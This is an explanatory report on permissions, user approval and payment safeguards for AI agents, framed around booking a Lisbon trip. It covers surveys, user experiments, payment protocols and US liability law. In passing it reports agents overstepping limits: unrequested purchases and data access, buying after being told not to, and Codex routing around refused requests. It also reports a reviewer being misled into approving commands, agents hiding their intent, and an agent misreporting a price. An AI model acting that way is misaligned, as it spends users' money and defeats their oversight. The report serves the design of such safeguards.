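A reviewing model can handle cases nobody foresaw. It can recognise that €540 is more than $600, or that insurance wasn't part of the request, and unlike a person, it doesn't tire after 50 approvals. But it can be wrong in ways the traveller never sees. If the agent has copied the wrong return date into its plan, a reviewer that sees only the plan has no other date to check it against. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. They also note that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

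For the Lisbon trip, it would be better for code to enforce the $600 limit and the passport ban, and for a model to decide whether a purchase such as a seat upgrade counts as an extra. The model should be able to ask the user an additional question, but not to allow anything the code forbids. Progent can already work this way. A user can set fixed rules for every task, and the rules the model writes for a particular trip can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

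## What users expect and what they approve when asked

When no rule decides whether the agent may take a step, it has to ask the traveller. Asking protects travellers only if they read the question and notice when something is wrong. Surveys show how much people say they would let an agent do, and experiments show what they approve when it asks.

### Advice, booking and payment

In an online survey on April 7, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable with an AI shopping agent spending without their final approval. Most (56%) said they wouldn't let AI shop for them at all, and another 24% wanted to approve every transaction. Only 10% would let it spend more than $25 without approval, so very few would let it buy a $520 flight to Lisbon without asking. YouGov ran the poll for its own talk show and had no obvious reason to want a particular answer.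 However, the question was about shopping in general rather than travel.

In another poll of 1,000 Americans, which YouGov prepared with the payment company Visa, 42% said they were likely to let AI make purchases for them. Of those, 81% wouldn't be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorisation. So only about 8% of the whole sample were both likely to use such an agent and comfortable with it spending that much without authorisation.

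A larger survey, of 2,500 US adults by CBS News and YouGov in March 2026, had similar results on which tasks people would hand over. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that Americans were comfortable with AI searching online or proofreading, but less comfortable with it handling their finances.

Most of the surveys about travel come from companies with something to sell. webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026) covers one by the consultancy McKinsey and Skift Research, which studies the travel industry. HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity company, surveyed Americans about planning holidays with AI. Customer Experience Dive reported on a survey by Accenture, another consultancy. WebWire's *Would you let AI manage your next trip?* is a press release from Amadeus, which sells technology to airlines and hotels.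 Two other surveys are about shopping. Chain Store Age's *Visa* describes one from the payment company Visa, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported on one for the marketing agency Croud.

| Sponsor | Sample | Advice | Booking or buying | Buying without asking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skift Research and McKinsey | Travellers, number not stated | 67% comfortable with AI comparing options | About half would let it book a flight or hotel | Not stated | webindia123, September 2026 |
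| HUMAN Security | Americans | 59% trust it to compare prices | 43% comfortable if they approve before payment | 12% comfortable | HUMAN Security |
| Accenture | Nearly 3,000 consumers | Nearly 90% would use it to plan and find options | Under a third would let it make the final decision, but not pay | 7% would let it shop and pay | Customer Experience Dive |
| Amadeus | 1,000 travellers, half of them regular business travellers | 74% have planned a trip with AI | Not stated | 20% would allow it within a set budget | WebWire, November 2026 |
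| Visa | US consumers | 58% comfortable with it comparing prices | 38% comfortable with it completing a purchase | About 60% would allow no spending | Chain Store Age |
| Croud | Over 2,000 US consumers | Not stated | Not stated | 69% would allow it for some purchase | ConsumerAffairs, 2026 |

The most useful comparison in the table is between HUMAN Security's two figures on AI booking travel. The questions differed mainly in whether the user would approve the payment. The share of respondents who were comfortable fell from 43% with that approval to 12% without it. As a security company, HUMAN Security may benefit from public unease about AI, but any bias in its sample probably affected both answers.

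Small changes in the wording of a survey question can produce very different results. Only 20% of travellers in the Amadeus survey would let AI spend within a budget without further approval. In another Amadeus survey, of 3,000 travellers, 68% said they would probably use an assistant that "suggests and books transport options", according to Tourexpi. The same person could easily want such an assistant and refuse to let it spend without approval, because an assistant that books a train may still ask before it pays.

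Croud's 69% counts anyone who would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. That purchase could be a household item such as washing powder, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict YouGov's result. ConsumerAffairs also cautioned that Croud had commissioned the research and announced the results itself. Expedia has an interest in its own survey too. Xavi Amatriain, writing for the company, reported that 68% of travellers preferred booking with a trusted travel brand to booking on an AI platform.

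Few people rule out automated booking for good. In the Skift and McKinsey survey, 74% preferred to finalise bookings themselves, but only 14% said nothing would persuade them to let AI do it. Being able to review and change the details before confirmation would build trust for 52%. Many travellers may still be undecided. In autumn 2025, the travel protection company Global Rescue asked travellers whether they would consider using an AI agent for their next international trip. According to Travel Market Report, 22% said yes, 40% said no and 38% were unsure.

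On this evidence, most travellers would expect the Lisbon agent to search and compare freely but stop before paying. Dots and Muse match that expectation by default, since both ask before a purchase. But most people in these surveys were imagining an agent they had never used. Only 16% in the Skift and McKinsey survey had completed a booking with an AI tool. People who want to approve a purchase also may not check it carefully when asked.

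### A simulated day of requests

Ting Yan tested how people respond to such questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an online experiment on August 4 and 5, 2026 with US adults from outside the software industry. The 113 people in the final sample each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which included clearing an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip.

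The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach.

Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve everything.** They allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, had checked each action before the study. It allowed eight and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
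- **Own rules.** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
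| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design, so the better-protected groups weren't refusing everything.

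The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 people in this group, the agent attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The agent asked users about the other 199, and they approved 133 and refused 66. Users had therefore approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

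Some of the "ask" choices made sense at the time. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the unwanted extras, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions in total. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything required in that category, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". Like travellers setting rules before a trip, they didn't know what the agent would try.

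Setting rules didn't clearly save time. Participants who set rules answered about seven fewer questions than those who approved everything, but writing the rules used up much of the time they saved. The saving could grow over weeks of use, since people would set the rules only once.

### Insurance and a lounge pass

The table shows how often users approved each overreach action when the agent asked. For users' own rules, it covers only people whose rule was "ask".

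| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
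| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The figures for people who set their own rules aren't directly comparable with the others, because the 74% approval rate excludes the ten people who chose "never" for private information and so were never asked about their messages. These ten were probably among the most cautious.

But this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people with their own rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those approved the insurance. Even if the other four had all chosen "never", 19 out of 35 (54%) would have bought it, still well above the 35% among people who approved everything. The overall blocking rates don't have this problem, because they count every overreach action, including those that "never" rules stopped.

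Approving an action also doesn't prove the user made a mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport, but almost everyone let it, probably because the call seemed useful and harmless. A $12 insurance policy may be a good buy for some people. Yan's blocking rate therefore measures how well people kept the agent to its original task, which isn't quite the same as how well they protected their own interests.

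Some approvals conflicted with what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions such as whether an assistant should buy an optional extra they hadn't asked for. Participants in the own-rules group later received 56 requests for a kind of overreach to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Yan couldn't tell whether they had changed their minds on seeing the actual price and purpose or had clicked without much thought.

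The experiment also doesn't show why people who set their own rules approved more. Perhaps people who have just set four rules feel they have already made the important decisions and treat the remaining questions as a formality.

### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, participants rated how far they agreed with five statements, including whether they felt in control and understood what each decision allowed. They reported feeling highly in control under all three designs. The own-rules group's ratings did not differ reliably from those of the other two groups, although it had let through about one more overreach action per person than the automatic review group.

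A company that only asks customers whether they feel in control could therefore fail to notice that its permission system is weak. The Lisbon traveller might choose "ask" for all spending, feel well protected, and still end up with insurance and a lounge pass they hadn't planned to buy.

Yan suggests showing people the consequences of a rule before they choose it. Next to "ask", for example, an agent could list a few typical actions it would ask about and estimate how often it would ask. It could also propose narrower rules after the user has made several decisions. If a traveller keeps approving messages to the same hotel, the agent could suggest allowing those messages while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

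The experiment has several limits. Participants received a flat $10, and the agent spent no real money and used no real accounts. People might check a lounge pass more carefully if the $25 were theirs, or less carefully at the end of a long day. The three designs differed in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing rules. The four categories were also broad, and more specific rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask".

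Yan, the only author, put all the later recruits in the own-rules group to bring its size closer to that of the others. This broke the random assignment, since people who joined later could have differed from the first participants. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the own-rules group had only 16 people but still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the late recruits, though a larger study by another team would make it more convincing.

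### When a "never" rule misses

In the experiment, the rules worked perfectly because Yan had assigned every action to a category in advance. A real agent needs software to decide, for example, whether a hotel's booking tool counts as "spending money". Yan separately built and tested such a classifier, which used an AI model to assign each tool to one or more categories based on its name, description and input fields.

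Yan compared the results with labels that three people had given to 120 tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools that the rule didn't cover. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11%, but raised unnecessary blocks and interruptions to 7% of harmless tools. In the remaining misses, the classifier was confident but wrong.

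Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary set might produce fewer errors. But none of the descriptions was intentionally misleading, as an attacker's might be. The classifier also judged each tool as a whole rather than each use of it. If one travel tool can both check a room's price and reserve the room, a "never spend" rule would either block the price check or allow the reservation.

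### Approval fatigue

People often develop approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as they answer more of them, because saying yes is usually right. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times during a booking and one request contains a mistake. A traveller who approves all 20 without reading is right 19 times, and each harmless approval makes the next request seem less worth reading. If the mistake is a wrong return date, the traveller may not discover it until they check in.

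Software developers have more experience with permission requests from AI agents than most travellers do, because coding agents often ask before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could report more than one habit).

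A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said that after seeing similar requests again and again, "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Deadlines also made people less careful.

These are self-reports, and people may have described themselves too favorably. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but 48% said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited part of the sample through their contacts and social media, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

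Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This could reflect fatigue, but attentive users would also approve 93% of the prompts if 93% of the requests were reasonable. To measure fatigue, researchers need to know how often people approve bad requests and whether that rate rises as the prompts accumulate.

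Yan's experiment provides some evidence about bad requests. The people who answered the most questions also blocked the most overreach, which isn't what fatigue would predict. They spent about 8 seconds on each question, compared with about 12 seconds under automatic review. Eighteen questions in roughly 11 minutes may be too few to wear people down. Fatigue could still matter over months of use, which is what the developers were describing.

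A person who books two trips a year might not approve that many requests from an agent that only books travel. But a dot or Muse also handles email, shopping and appointments, so the traveller may have approved hundreds of other requests before being asked about the Lisbon flight.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The researchers recommend showing in the request whether the user can reverse the action.

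Fatigue is also a problem for systems that learn from past decisions, such as the permission model that Wu and colleagues trained. If the traveller answered earlier requests without thinking, the model could learn to repeat those answers. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated approval shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. On the Lisbon trip, a traveller might refuse a request to enter their passport number on a hotel's website, and the agent might then give the hotel the number by email. The traveller may have meant "not on this form" or "don't give the hotel my passport number at all".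 Salerno and colleagues want agents to let users say which they mean.

### Trusting a plan that looks right

Unrequested insurance is fairly easy to recognise as an extra, but a mistake in something the traveller did request is harder to spot. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 online participants and an agent that wrote a plan before carrying it out. The six simulated tasks included booking a return flight from London to Amsterdam, planning a week in Japan and paying a credit card bill.

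The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome.

Three of the six original plans were correct and three had flaws. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% of participants trusted the correct plans, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate overall, and it sometimes introduced errors into correct plans.

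He and colleagues think the plans were persuasive because they were clear, logically ordered and covered most of what the user had requested. Some flaws were also technical. In a currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action, but a step with two actions is still harder to notice than a wrong date.

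The failure in the Japan trip is closer to an ordinary booking error. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without step-by-step checks, the final result was right only 3% to 6% of the time. With checks, it was right 22% or 23% of the time, so more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong. To catch the problem, participants had to compare the itinerary with the original request, and many evidently didn't.

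The agent booked the Amsterdam flight correctly 98% of the time without user involvement and 90% to 92% of the time with it, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable. People can make a correct booking wrong by intervening, and participants found the work more demanding when they were involved in both planning and execution.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The findings about people are more likely to still apply. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their flawed plans are likely to look at least as convincing.

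### Well-placed trust

A traveller's trust in an agent is well placed when they rely on it where it is likely to be right and check or refuse where it is likely to be wrong. Researchers usually call this calibrated trust or appropriate reliance, and He and colleagues distinguish the attitude (trust) from the behaviour (reliance). A traveller over-relies on the agent by approving a ticket with the wrong date, and under-relies on it by repeating every search by hand when its results are always correct.

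A high level of trust can therefore be well placed or badly placed, depending on the agent. A simple way to check is to compare how often people accept good proposals and bad ones:

D = (share of good proposals accepted) − (share of bad proposals accepted)

D is zero if people accept everything or refuse everything. It reaches 100 percentage points only if they accept every good proposal and refuse every bad one.

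Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of both the sound and the faulty ones. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action individually allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach, a difference of about 54 points. The measures aren't identical, because the first group stated its trust in a plan and the second decided whether an action could run. But the type of error probably explains much of the large gap between the two results. Yan's participants could recognise a lounge pass as an extra from a one-line description, while those in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to find a fault in a plan that looked complete.

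For the Lisbon booking, a confirmation is therefore likely to be better at preventing an unwanted purchase than at catching a wrong detail in a purchase the traveller wants. The agent could make wrong details easier to see by showing the request beside the result, for example "you asked to return on May 16; this flight returns on May 17". This only works if the agent shows the traveller's original words rather than its own version of the request.

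Asking users to confirm intermediate steps may also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end. A traveller who checks the dates on the shortlist can correct them before the agent compares fares, chooses a hotel and fills in forms. Each check adds another question, so it is best to save checks for details that later steps depend on.

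Travellers can't easily learn from experience how much to trust an agent. Someone who books two trips a year with an agent that gets one trip in 50 wrong would see a mistake about once every 25 years. After ten successful trips, they could reasonably think that the agent usually works, but they couldn't tell an error rate of 2% from one of 0.2%. They would need published results from ordinary bookings, rather than from deliberately difficult tests like OpenAI's, broken down by the kind of mistake.

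## Paying: how an approval is tied to a purchase, and who bears a mistake

Most current products ask the traveller before paying, but the companies that move the money also need to know what the traveller approved. A traveller who approves "$420 to the airline for the Lisbon flight" authorises the agent to spend one sum with one seller on one ticket, and that authority presumably lapses if the agent doesn't buy the ticket soon. If a card is saved in an airline account, however, whoever is signed in can use it at any time to buy any ticket the credit limit allows, and the bank sees an ordinary purchase from an airline.

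According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised. The bank therefore usually can't tell whether an agent did only what it was allowed to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework that would give all three access to this information. In the meantime, several companies have built their own ways to tie an approval to a purchase.

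### Buying the flight with ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, combines a confirmation with a payment token. The token substitutes for the card number, so an agent can pay without seeing the card details. The Lisbon traveller adds a card once. A dot then finds the flight and proceeds to the payment page. The traveller reviews the items and total, chooses the card and approves the purchase with Face ID or a similar check.

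The card network issues the token only after that, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The token has its own number, security code and expiry date, so it works at an existing checkout. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the airline sees that card's number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*.

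The order of these steps protects the traveller. A dot that forgot to ask, or that was following a planted instruction, would reach the payment page with no token to enter. When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, by contrast, it could use a card saved in his grocery account. The Lisbon traveller gets the full benefit of Wallet only after removing the saved card from the airline account.

Approving a purchase doesn't guarantee a ticket. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may flag an agent's legitimate purchases, causing them to be declined or cancelled. It is therefore safer to wait for the airline's ticket number before paying for a non-refundable room.

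OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says Wallet will initially be available through dots to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Users must be at least 18 and have an eligible US-issued card. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now, according to Constantin, so it doesn't yet earn a commission when a dot buys something its user didn't want.

OpenAI wants to loosen the approval step later. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. The traveller would approve these limits in advance instead of each purchase. OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. Demand may be low for now, since few people in YouGov's April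 survey wanted a shopping agent to spend without their final approval.

### Signed approvals

An approval is more useful if the airline and the card companies can check it themselves, which a digital signature makes possible. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether it has changed since.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for such approvals. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is continuing work on the core specification. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the user's approval into two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle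 the card.

If the traveller is present, the Lisbon flight purchase would work like this:

1. The agent asks the airline for a checkout containing the flights, dates and total. The airline signs it to signal that it will honour the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
3. The traveller sees the checkout on that screen and approves it, which produces the signed mandates. Sellers can check the traveller's own signature or accept one from an agent company they trust.
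4. The credential provider, the company that supplies the card details or a token, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment.
5. The airline checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this purchase. Both then issue signed receipts.

A hash connects the approval to the purchase. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one digit of the document produces a different code. Let C be the checkout the traveller approved, C′ the one the airline is about to complete, and H the function that calculates the hash. The mandate contains H(C), and the airline may go ahead only if:

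H(C′) = H(C)

AP2 needs this protection because it treats the agent as a potential attacker, which may follow planted instructions or make a mistake. Ordinary code must do all the checking. This would also prevent one problem in Fowler's egg purchase, when Operator reported the wrong total. An agent using AP2 could still misstate the price in a chat, but changing the total in the seller's signed checkout would invalidate the signature.

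AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. For the Lisbon trip, the traveller might approve any return flight leaving on May 12 and returning on May 16 for up to $500. The agent has to repeat what it thinks the traveller wants, and the traveller confirms it with a biometric or similar check. The signed conditions form an open mandate. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the final purchase with its own key, and the airline and card companies compare that purchase with the conditions.

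Several rules limit what the agent can do with an open mandate. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A seller that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm. The agent must not try another checkout under the same mandate unless the previous one was rejected, which forbids it from buying two $450 tickets under a $500 limit. But that last rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 treats the agent as the least trusted part of the system. The credential provider is probably best placed to notice a second attempt, because it sees each Payment Mandate before releasing the money.

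The Lisbon traveller can't count on any of this yet. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a companion standard that covers the rest of a purchase, and its *AP2 Mandates* explains how AP2 fits into it. Under the August 2026 version of UCP, the mandates apply only if both the seller and the agent's platform support them. If the airline's site doesn't support them, a browsing agent has to use the ordinary checkout.

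### A live ticket sale

On November 12, 2026, four companies announced that an AI travel agent had sold a real airline ticket using a similar check. They were Travelport, which connects travel sellers to airlines' fares; Booked AI, which runs the agent; Basis Theory, which stores card data; and Mastercard. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the sale as a demonstration and gives no date for a commercial launch.

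Booked AI's agent retrieved live offers from a major airline through Travelport. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat and approved a specific booking and amount. Basis Theory kept the card number in its vault, and Mastercard's Agent Pay service supplied a token for the payment. After the payment went through, Travelport and the airline's systems made the booking and issued the ticket.

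Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system tied the approval to the transaction. The payment wouldn't have gone ahead if the transaction had differed from what the user approved, and any later purchase would have needed a new approval from the cardholder. The airline remained the merchant.

The sale is good evidence that a major airline's existing booking systems can work with this kind of approval. But the companies announced a successful purchase, which is weak evidence of how the check performs when something goes wrong. They didn't name the airline or disclose the route or price.

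### From $420 to $455

Suppose the Lisbon traveller approves a $420 fare, but the fare rises to $455 before the agent can pay. The agent then adds a checked bag for $150, bringing the total to $605. Whether the $605 leaves the traveller's account depends on how the agent pays.

Besides Wallet, OpenAI has the *Delegated Payment Spec*, a set of technical rules for the payment processors that sellers use. The spec limits each token to a maximum amount and gives it an expiry date. The table includes the spec with a maximum of $420.

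| How the agent pays | The fare rises to $455 | A bag brings the total to $605 |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved in the airline account | The payment goes through unless the agent stops to ask | The same |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The traveller should have to review and approve the new total | The traveller should have to approve this total too |
| Delegated Payment Spec, maximum $420 | The token doesn't cover the payment | The token doesn't cover the payment |
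| AP2, traveller present | The old approval no longer matches, so the traveller must approve the new checkout | The traveller must approve again |
| AP2, traveller away, limit $500 | The payment goes through if the flight meets the other conditions | The payment fails because it is over the limit |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The payment stops | The payment stops |

The Wallet row is less certain than the others. OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase, but Pogorelec doesn't mention a spending cap on the token, so it is unclear whether the card network would refuse a $455 charge if the traveller had approved $420, or whether only OpenAI's software would catch the difference.

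Requiring the approval to match the purchase exactly gives the traveller the most control, but it can be inconvenient. If the fare fell to $390, the old AP2 approval would fail as it does at $455, because the hash changes either way. The last seat might also sell while the agent waits for the traveller to answer. If the agent checks the final price and the cost of a bag before it asks, the traveller has to approve only once, for $605.

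Approving a maximum amount avoids some of these delays but leaves the agent more freedom. Under a simple $500 cap, the agent could buy the flight for $420 and add an $80 insurance policy. An AP2 open mandate can also restrict what the agent buys, though someone has to think of insurance when setting the conditions.

### What a signature can't prove

A signed approval is strong evidence that the user agreed to pay this sum to this seller for these items. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the details of a dispute. If the traveller approved $420 and the airline charged $455, the comparison would show the $35 difference.

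The signature can't prove that the agent chose the right flight. Suppose the traveller asked to return on May 16, but the agent selected May 17 and the traveller approved the purchase without noticing. The airline's checkout would contain May 17, the hash would match and every signature would be valid. The record would help the airline, because it would show that May 17 was on the traveller's screen before they approved the purchase.

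AP2 presents the signed mandate as a solution to agents buying the wrong thing because they have invented or misunderstood something. That works only if the user notices the error. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* usually trusted flawed plans, and a signature wouldn't have made the flaws easier to see. AP2 also relies on the agent to work out what the user wants and write the mandates. If the agent writes the wrong date into an open mandate, the card companies will enforce that date.

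The traveller could also approve two purchases that don't fit together, such as an overnight flight on May 12 and a hotel room for the same night. The airline and the hotel each check a separate checkout against a separate approval, so both checks would pass.

### Authority that follows the task

A signed mandate also doesn't stop an agent that pays through an ordinary login. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, an August article in Fortune, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's maker has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task.

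Permission to use an account often lasts much longer than a single task. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that connection still allows a purchase today. The shop sees valid access and completes the order. It can't know about the user's instructions to the agent, because they never left the agent company's systems.

Luitel argues that evidence of the user's authority should follow the task across every service. The agent company would turn the user's request into limits that other companies' software can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show them to the user for approval. It would then sign a record connecting the user's account, the agent and the task. Each request the agent made would include a random reference number. Before completing an order, the seller would check the signed limits and refuse a purchase they didn't allow,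 even if the agent's login permitted it. Each company would log its decision under the same reference number.

If the Lisbon traveller had only asked for a comparison of flights, the airline would therefore reject the agent's attempt to buy one. The airline could check whether an agent with access also had authority to buy. This would also help with some misunderstandings, because the agent company would keep the traveller's original words alongside the limits. An investigator could then see whether the traveller wrote May 16 and the software changed it to May 17.

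The proposal needs many companies to cooperate, because a single hotel that accepts a valid login without checking the limits can let an unwanted booking through. Sellers would have to pay for the new checks, and the immediate effect would be that they turn away orders. Avoiding disputes might make that worthwhile for airlines, but a small Lisbon hotel would have less to gain. There is also a privacy risk, because even a random number can link someone's activity across services. Luitel suggests making each number short-lived and showing it only to companies involved in the task.

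US policymakers have started on part of this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying delegated authority. But the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that work inside organisations and leaves for later those arriving from outside, such as one booking a consumer's flight.

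### Does a wrong booking bind the traveller?

Better records would show what happened, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the cost of the unwanted ticket. In the United States, that depends mainly on older rules about contracts, agency and cards.

Suppose the traveller asked only for a comparison, but the agent used the saved card to buy a non-refundable $420 ticket. The agent had no actual authority, express or implied. The airline could still argue that the agent had apparent authority, which exists when something a person said or did leads a seller to reasonably believe that someone else may act for them. The seller can't see a private instruction to the agent, so the instruction doesn't change that belief. If a company has sent the same employee to buy supplies for years, it usually can't reject an order on the grounds that it told the employee that morning to stop.

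A traveller who signs an agent in to an account with a card on file is in a similar position, but the doctrine doesn't fit perfectly. Software isn't a legal agent, and the airline may believe it is dealing with the traveller personally. A court might reach the same result more simply by treating the agent's clicks as the traveller's own.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by Illinois and 48 other states, supports that approach. New York has its own statute. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, written in 1999, such a program is a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results. The comments also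 allow for courts to reconsider this if programs become able to act autonomously.

Under Section 10 of the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system, such as ordering 11 tickets instead of one, can undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and not have benefited from the purchase.

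This probably wouldn't help the Lisbon traveller much. Airlines usually show a review page before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the date. The section also covers an error "made by the individual", but the traveller's software made this one. The traveller could argue that the software's error is theirs too, since the law attributes its purchases to them. No US court appears to have decided whether section 10 covers a mistake by a consumer's own AI agent.

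The ordinary law of mistake is also hard to use. A buyer who makes a mistake that the seller didn't share can usually cancel only if the seller knew or should have known about it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline has no reason to suspect that someone who bought a May 17 return wanted May 16.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were binding. To decide whether the mistake invalidated the trades, the court considered what the programmer had known when writing the software, because the software always responded to the same input in the same way. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent based on a language model, since no programmer wrote the rules for when it buys a ticket.

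The traveller might try to recover the money from the agent's maker instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. But Air Canada was responsible for its own website, and the Lisbon traveller's airline gave correct information. The maker's terms usually limit its liability and tell users to check the agent's work. US courts don't appear to have settled whether such terms protect the maker when a consumer agent makes a purchase its user didn't authorise.

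### Disputing the card charge

US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The limit may not apply when an agent buys a ticket the traveller told it not to buy, because the law defines unauthorised use narrowly. Someone other than the cardholder must have used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder must have received no benefit.

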